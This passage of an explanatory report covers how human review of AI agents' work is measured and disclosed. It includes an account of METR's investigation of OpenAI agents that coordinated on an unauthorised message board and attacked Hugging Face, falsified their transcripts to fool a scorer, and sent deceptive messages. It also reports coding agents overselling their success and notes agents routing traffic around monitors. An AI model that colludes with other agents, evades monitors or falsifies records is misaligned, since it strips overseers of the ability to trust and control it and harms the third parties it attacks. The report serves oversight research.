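The incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested these ideas on a much larger scale. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. OpenAI says that agents should be isolated from one another in most of its tests and training, and that only some tasks allow them to delegate work. The research organisation METR later investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

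None of these agents had started another, so no parent link could have connected them. Someone following the links from each task to its subagents would have seen about 1,200 separate pieces of work.

After the alert on 27 June, responders at OpenAI traced the suspicious activity to agents using an earlier improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI shut down the affected service and revoked the agents' credentials. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the board, or did not see what it meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day.

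OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July by comparing records with Hugging Face; neither company's logs had been enough alone. After another alert, OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion into its own systems. Its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the outside storage account.

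### How METR rebuilt the exchange

OpenAI gave METR a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After the fragments were reassembled, the board held roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, plus a few thousand that METR could not classify. A second count, based on the reads and writes recorded in agents' transcripts, came to about 110,000 messages. METR thinks this is too high, partly because it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post. The number of messages therefore ranges from 70,000 to 1.2 million depending on what counts as a message, and a company reporting what share it reviewed would have to specify which count it used.

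The transcripts gave the start and end of each run but no times for the actions in between. METR estimated these from times the agent saw during the run, such as one in a website's reply. METR tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them. The typical error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. A timestamp on each step would have made the estimates unnecessary.

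METR used the board as the second record to check how complete its transcripts were. Its first set held about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a random sample of 100 messages from the board, 15 concerned the attack, and METR could find the agents that wrote only three of those. OpenAI's larger check suggested that this set contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. METR drew another 100 messages and tried to trace them in the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts.

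| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concluded that its record covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, chance could shift that estimate by about five points either way. The first set, drawn from steps that already looked suspicious, had covered only 30 per cent, which shows that a record built this way can leave out most of what agents did.

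Some actions are missing from the record because an agent's working environment reset to an earlier state. METR estimates that these resets erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the board. Two messages in the sample came from an agent that had lost its record this way, and in its later reasoning it mentioned seeing messages it didn't remember sending. Another message appeared about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended, because a background script was still posting.

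The comparison would not have revealed a false entry. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had falsified the record. One agent appeared to run a command that prints the word "REAL", but the transcript shows the reply "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, on the false assumption that it would read their transcripts. METR found only small, obvious tests but can't rule out subtler cases. Substituting a command doesn't change the number of steps, so the company would also need to check some entries against what actually happened.

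### How much of it people read

The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and a person would need about 50 hours to read one million. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with parts of many transcripts, mostly parts the AI agents had selected. METR does not report what share of the messages or transcripts the investigators read.

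It acknowledges the weakness of this arrangement. The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's deceptive message to Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators.

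METR still learned far more than three people could have by reading alone, and the message tracing gives some support to its main figures, though AI agents did the tracing too. The investigation produced a usable estimate of how complete the record was, but it did not estimate how much of the record people examined.

### When the record loses the reviewer

The agents in the Hugging Face case weren't supposed to communicate, but in many companies agents pass work to one another by design, and details can disappear at each handover. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated five such workflows and used ten models in most of the tests.

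In one workflow, agents had to send a contract to a suitable reviewer, and only one reviewer had access to the relevant company policy. The workflow bypassed that reviewer in 149 of 240 episodes, or 62.1 per cent. The rate was 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra and 92 per cent with Mistral Large 3. Information about who had reviewed the contract was still available at approval in only nine episodes, or 3.8 per cent. An approver who learns only that someone has reviewed a contract can't tell whether the reviewer had read the policy. The full chain of failures reached approval in just six episodes, so the damage was smaller than the other figures suggest.

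Another workflow shows why the record of an approval must include its context. A finance manager says in a meeting that he personally leans towards an 18 per cent discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. A summary leaves out the lack of committee approval, the customer database lists the request as reviewed, and the customer receives an email that presents the discount as approved. In 38 of 150 episodes, the final email was wrong about whether the discount had been approved or submitted. A count of approvals in the database would have included some that nobody gave.

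Permissions can also be lost when one agent asks another for help. In 70 of 90 episodes of a third workflow, restricted information, such as an employee's performance rating, reached a person who was not entitled to it. The specialist agent could have checked what the person was allowed to see, but it never did. Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow so that each request included the person's permissions. In 20 new episodes, there were no such disclosures, and all 20 requests still received a response. The retest used only one model set-up, and the workflows were built to give these failures a chance to occur, so the rates don't apply to ordinary offices.

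They also tested whether an AI auditor's findings could be traced back to the record. When asked for an ordinary written report, the auditor detected 43 of 44 planted failures, but only 42 of its 87 findings cited steps that a program could locate in the trace. When it had to cite the exact steps behind each finding, it detected all 44, and the program could locate the cited steps for 80 of its 81 findings. A cited step may still not prove the claim, but a person can look it up and decide, as long as the trace gives each step an identifier.

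## How should the review of agent work be counted and reported?

With a usable trace, the billing company can count the steps its engineers have read, but it has to decide which count to report. After a month of similar repairs, it could truthfully claim that people had examined 100 per cent, 25 per cent or 10 per cent of the same month's work, depending on which count it used.

### Four measures of coverage

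| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Deliverable coverage | Deliverables examined ÷ deliverables produced |
| Step coverage | Recorded steps examined ÷ recorded steps |
| Coverage of consequential steps | Consequential steps examined ÷ consequential steps recorded |
| Risk-weighted coverage | Sum of the weights of examined steps ÷ sum of the weights of all recorded steps |

Deliverable coverage is the easiest to count. But it stays at 100 per cent even if the agents upload customer data along the way, and a one-line change counts the same as a 1,000-line change.

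Step coverage counts all recorded steps equally, so reading a file search raises it as much as reading the upload, and an engineer could improve the figure by scrolling through searches. It also excludes steps that the trace didn't record. If the trace holds 90 per cent of the steps taken and people examined 10 per cent of those, they examined 9 per cent of all the agent's steps.

Counting only consequential steps focuses attention where a mistake is hardest to repair. But it misses faults made up of ordinary steps, such as the biologists' agent using one fly to represent the group. It also depends on correct labels. The upload was an ordinary command, and if the software that sorts steps labels it as routine, the upload won't be counted.

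For the risk-weighted version, the company weights each step by how much harm it could do. Equal weights give plain step coverage, while giving ordinary steps zero weight and consequential steps equal weight gives coverage of consequential steps. For anything in between, the company has to judge how much more harm an upload could do than a file read. It should fix the weights before it knows which steps people read, so that it can't choose the weights that give the best figure.

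All four measures need a definition of "examined". A workable minimum is that the person opened the step's content and noted what they checked. An approval click is not enough, since the tester study showed how often people approve dangerous commands.

Even then, coverage measures only what reviewers do. *Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes this from how well people think they are overseeing an agent and whether their oversight works. It concludes that neither activity nor confidence nor a correct final result is enough to show that someone is really overseeing the agent.

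Coverage also doesn't measure how much review the work needed. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. If the billing company's agents do ten times as many repairs next month and the engineers read the same number of steps, step coverage falls to a tenth of its old level, but whether the gap has grown depends on how risky the new repairs are.

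### One hundred repairs

Suppose the company's agents complete 100 repairs in a month, each with 200 steps, two of them consequential. The engineers read all 100 code changes. They also read the full traces of ten randomly chosen repairs, including their 20 consequential steps. In other repairs, they examine 30 consequential steps at approval prompts and note what they checked.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
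|---|---|---|
| Deliverable coverage | 100 ÷ 100 | 100% |
| Step coverage | (2,000 + 30) ÷ 20,000 | About 10% |
| Coverage of consequential steps | (20 + 30) ÷ 200 | 25% |
| Risk-weighted coverage | (50 × 100 + 1,980) ÷ (200 × 100 + 19,800) | About 17.5% |

In the last row, a consequential step weighs as much as 100 ordinary ones. A weight of 10 would give about 11 per cent, and a weight of 1,000 about 24 per cent.

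Now suppose that 20 of the tasks have a fault that shows in the code change, such as refunds that still round wrongly. Another 20 have a fault that shows only in the steps, such as an upload. The engineers catch 70 per cent of the faults that show in the change, which is 14. If the hidden faults are spread evenly, two of them are in the ten traces the engineers read, and the engineers catch half of those:

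(14 + 1) ÷ 40 = 37.5%

The engineers have found 70 per cent of the visible faults and 5 per cent of the hidden ones. The combined figure depends on the mix of the two, so a company whose agents made only visible faults would score 70 per cent with the same review habits.

These rates are invented. The calculation also assumes that no task has two faults, that the traces are complete, that reading a trace doesn't help anyone find a visible fault, and that the engineers find no faults through the approval prompts. To relax the last assumption, which is severe, suppose the 30 prompts come from 30 different tasks, which would contain about six hidden faults. If each fault lies in one of its task's two consequential steps, the engineers would see about three of them. Catching half of those would raise the total to 16.5 faults, or about 41 per cent. Catching 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers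 did, would bring the total to 15.4, or 38.5 per cent. In both cases, most of the hidden faults would remain.

A real company wouldn't know that there were 40 faults. It would know only that its engineers had found 15, one of them in the traces. They could easily have found none there. With these rates, each trace they open has a one in ten chance of leading to a find, so the chance that ten traces lead to none is roughly

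0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

In about one month out of three, a company with 20 hidden faults would report that its engineers had read ten traces and found nothing wrong.

### When does a task count as reviewed?

Many organisations will want to say how many tasks people reviewed, so they need a rule for what counts as reviewed. One option is to count a task as reviewed when somebody has read the deliverable. The billing company would then report 100 reviewed tasks.

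The best argument for this rule is that the customer uses the deliverable, and in the illustration, reading it found 14 of the 15 faults. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, notes that researchers consider reviewing outputs key to overseeing any AI system. The rule is also easy to apply, because code-hosting sites already record who reviewed a change. Its drawback is that the company could stop opening traces and still report 100 per cent. A manager judged by that number has no reason to pay anyone to read steps.

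Under a stricter rule, a task counts as reviewed only if somebody also read the steps, so the company would report ten reviewed tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* gives the strongest reason for this rule. Agents are built to choose their own actions, so nobody can list and test every possible sequence in advance, and somebody has to judge the steps an agent actually takes. The strict rule also matches what a customer would probably assume if told that an engineer had reviewed the agent's work.

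For some agents, the strict rule takes little time to follow. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. At half a minute per step, reading ten steps takes five minutes, but reading all 20,000 steps of the billing repairs would take about 167 hours. The engineers would spend an extra 150 hours to find ten of the hidden faults instead of one, or nearly 17 hours for each additional fault. That may be worthwhile if each one is a leak of customer data, but not if most are untidy messages.

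Even recording every step for review can be difficult. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. It argues that logging every model call, tool call and message between agents could become impractical, partly because different companies hold the data and don't share it. The strict rule is also all or nothing. It doesn't count the 30 consequential steps the engineers examined at prompts, or the 90 code changes they read without opening the trace, and it gives them an incentive to skim traces so that more tasks count.

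The company could instead report the two kinds of review separately, as 100 deliverables read and ten traces read in full, along with the coverage of consequential steps. A customer who cares only about correct invoices can look at the first number, and one who cares about data protection can look at the others. Separate reporting also follows the auditors' practice of recording the extent of a review. The main drawback is that people like a single number and will tend to quote the larger one. Step counts also may not be comparable between companies if one counts model calls and another counts tool calls.

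Separate reporting seems the best of these options for most organisations, because neither of the other rules lets an outsider tell what people did. The strict rule still makes sense where a missed step could do great harm, much as drug manufacturers must review the records of every batch.

### Which steps to read

If the engineers can read only about a tenth of the steps, they can do better than reading ten random traces. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and having people review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. For the billing company, this suggests reading three groups of steps:

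- all the consequential steps;
- a random sample of the rest;
- any step that a monitor flags, for example because the agent has never done anything like it before.

Sampling works best with whole traces, because a reviewer learns little from a single file read without the steps around it and can't see a skipped check in any one step. Suppose the engineers read all 200 consequential steps, the remaining 198 steps in each of five randomly chosen tasks, and 40 ordinary steps that the monitor flagged in other tasks. They spend two minutes on each consequential step, enough time to open the file the agent is sending, and half a minute on each of the others.

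| | Ten full traces and 30 prompts | Selected steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps examined | 2,030 | 1,230 |
| Step coverage | About 10% | About 6% |
| Coverage of consequential steps | 25% | 100% |
| Reading time | About 18 hours | About 15 hours |

Step coverage falls even though the engineers have now seen every consequential step. This is a good reason not to set a target for step coverage alone.

Whether the engineers find more faults depends on where the faults are. If half of the 20 hidden faults are in consequential steps and the engineers again catch half the faults in what they read, they find five there and, on average, a quarter of a fault in the five traces. With the 14 visible faults, that makes about 19 of 40, compared with 15 before, and the monitor's flags may add a few. But if every hidden fault is in an ordinary step, as the biologists' were, the engineers find only half a fault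 on average in the five traces, slightly fewer than if they had read ten.

The random sample can therefore reveal kinds of fault that nobody thought to look for, and consequential steps that carry the wrong label. It is also the only one of the three groups that the company can use to estimate how common a fault is across all its tasks. Flagged steps look worse than average because the monitor picked them as suspicious, so the company should report people's findings separately for each group.

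Five traces a month are far too few to find rare faults. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, in which an agent makes false or misleading claims about its success, in 1.8 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions it evaluated. At that rate, a sample needs 165 sessions for a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one case:

1 − 0.982¹⁶⁵ ≈ 0.95

If the reviewers catch only half of the cases they see, they need to review about 330 traces. At five traces a month, that would take more than five years. The company can reach that number sooner by pooling results from several teams, but only if their agents do similar work.

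The company also can't tell from the faults its reviewers find how many they miss. To measure this, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests inserting known bad outputs into the stream of approvals and checking whether people catch them. It also recommends tracking how many approvals each person handles per hour and how long they look at each one. If the load exceeds what a reviewer can sustain, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This is awkward for a company that bought agents for their speed, but otherwise it will keep counting reviews that people no longer have time to do properly.

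### What organisations publish about oversight

A few organisations now publish oversight figures, and most of them count something other than steps that people examined.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) comes closest to measuring deliverable coverage. It examined 230 agent-written code changes that public GitHub projects accepted between 7 May and 5 June 2026, excluding small personal projects. The record listed a human reviewer for 55.7 per cent of them, ranging from 33.3 per cent for Claude Code to 87.5 per cent for Cursor. Amplifying counts a reviewer only if they are neither the author of the change nor a bot, so it can miss a developer who carefully reads their own agent's change before accepting it. On the other hand, the record doesn't show how closely the listed reviewers read.

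Anthropic began publishing figures on its own agents in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The oversight measures cover how much agent activity the company monitors, how long review takes and how often it flags agents' behaviour, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the results for August. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before it ran. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. A second system read transcripts afterwards and flagged one or two in every 1,000. About 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers.

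Anthropic can therefore report 100 per cent coverage by a monitor on that platform. The 50 cases are the number people received, and a reader would need the total number of transcripts to calculate a share. The number of cases may also differ from the number of steps people read. In June, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reported that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. Someone who reads a summary of a session has examined few or none of its steps.

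*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates that OpenAI escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its internal coding sessions for human review. According to IT Brief UK, many of the escalated sessions came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the share of ordinary work escalated was smaller.

The work a company leaves out of its coverage figure can matter a great deal. In October, METR estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong qualified for monitoring, as CNA reported in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's March figure of 99.9 per cent, which was for coding traffic alone. The omitted work may also differ from the rest. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which uses public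 disclosures to describe a typical AI company, places the unmonitored remainder mainly in custom or local set-ups.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators check how much of the consequential traffic a monitor covers, including calls to subagents and activity that involves sensitive data or live systems. They would also test whether agents can route their own traffic around the monitor, and whether the company's rules send the riskiest activity to its strongest monitors.

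Other figures measure what an organisation permits. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August, 56 per cent of respondents, down from 75 per cent in July, said they already let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone or were preparing to within a year. Such a large drop in a month may partly reflect who answered. The survey can't show how much work goes unreviewed, because it counts an organisation that allows one kind of minor change without human review the same as one that allows nearly everything.

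Ranking agent systems by the share of their work that people review can favour the system that wastes more of its reviewers' time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. The second system needed less review, probably because it was better at indicating which of its answers might be wrong.

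Researchers have proposed measures closer to what a customer wants to know. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends planting flaws and publishing the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. It also recommends publishing three delays: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. If a monitor flagged the billing upload within a minute but nobody read the flag until Monday, the second delay would show how long the flag waited for review. GovAI likewise asks companies to report how long detection takes, and adds that planted attacks are informative only if they resemble real ones.

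The review of agent work should be reported with several figures, which Chan and colleagues recommend reading together because one can make up for another's weaknesses. For the billing company, a sensible set would be the share of deliverables reviewed, the share of consequential steps reviewed, the share of planted faults caught, and the delay before someone acts on a flag.

### Wording the disclosure

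"A human was in the loop" could describe someone who approved the plan, answered the prompts or read the finished change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that each of these people sees different information, and that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later tool call. A disclosure therefore has to name what the person examined. It should also state what they left unread, since readers will otherwise tend to assume they read everything.

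The disclosure should also say which record the reviewer used. An engineer who worked from the agent's own summary saw less than one who opened the trace, and Help Net Security reports that reviewers who read an agent's explanation tend to go along with its stated intent. If the trace is incomplete, the disclosure should include the company's estimate of how much of the agent's work it captures.

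The statement "our monitor found no problems" is likewise of little use unless the company also says which steps the monitor received and what it was set up to detect. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) follows one operator whose agents built and ran a software platform. The operator could check visible behaviour well on a test copy, but the clearest failures were in backups, audits, automated recovery and the monitoring itself. The paper concludes that people who delegate supervision to other agents must still account for what those agents observed and what their reports support.

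For the original billing repair, an honest note would be short: "One of our engineers read the whole code change, but nobody opened the trace of the agent's 200 steps." For the month of 100 repairs, the company could write:

> In September, two of our engineers read all 100 code changes that our agents submitted and examined 2,030 of the 20,000 recorded steps, including 50 of the 200 consequential ones. The steps they examined came from the full traces of ten randomly chosen tasks and from 30 approval prompts in other tasks. No person examined the remaining steps. The traces hold about 90 per cent of the agents' outgoing requests.
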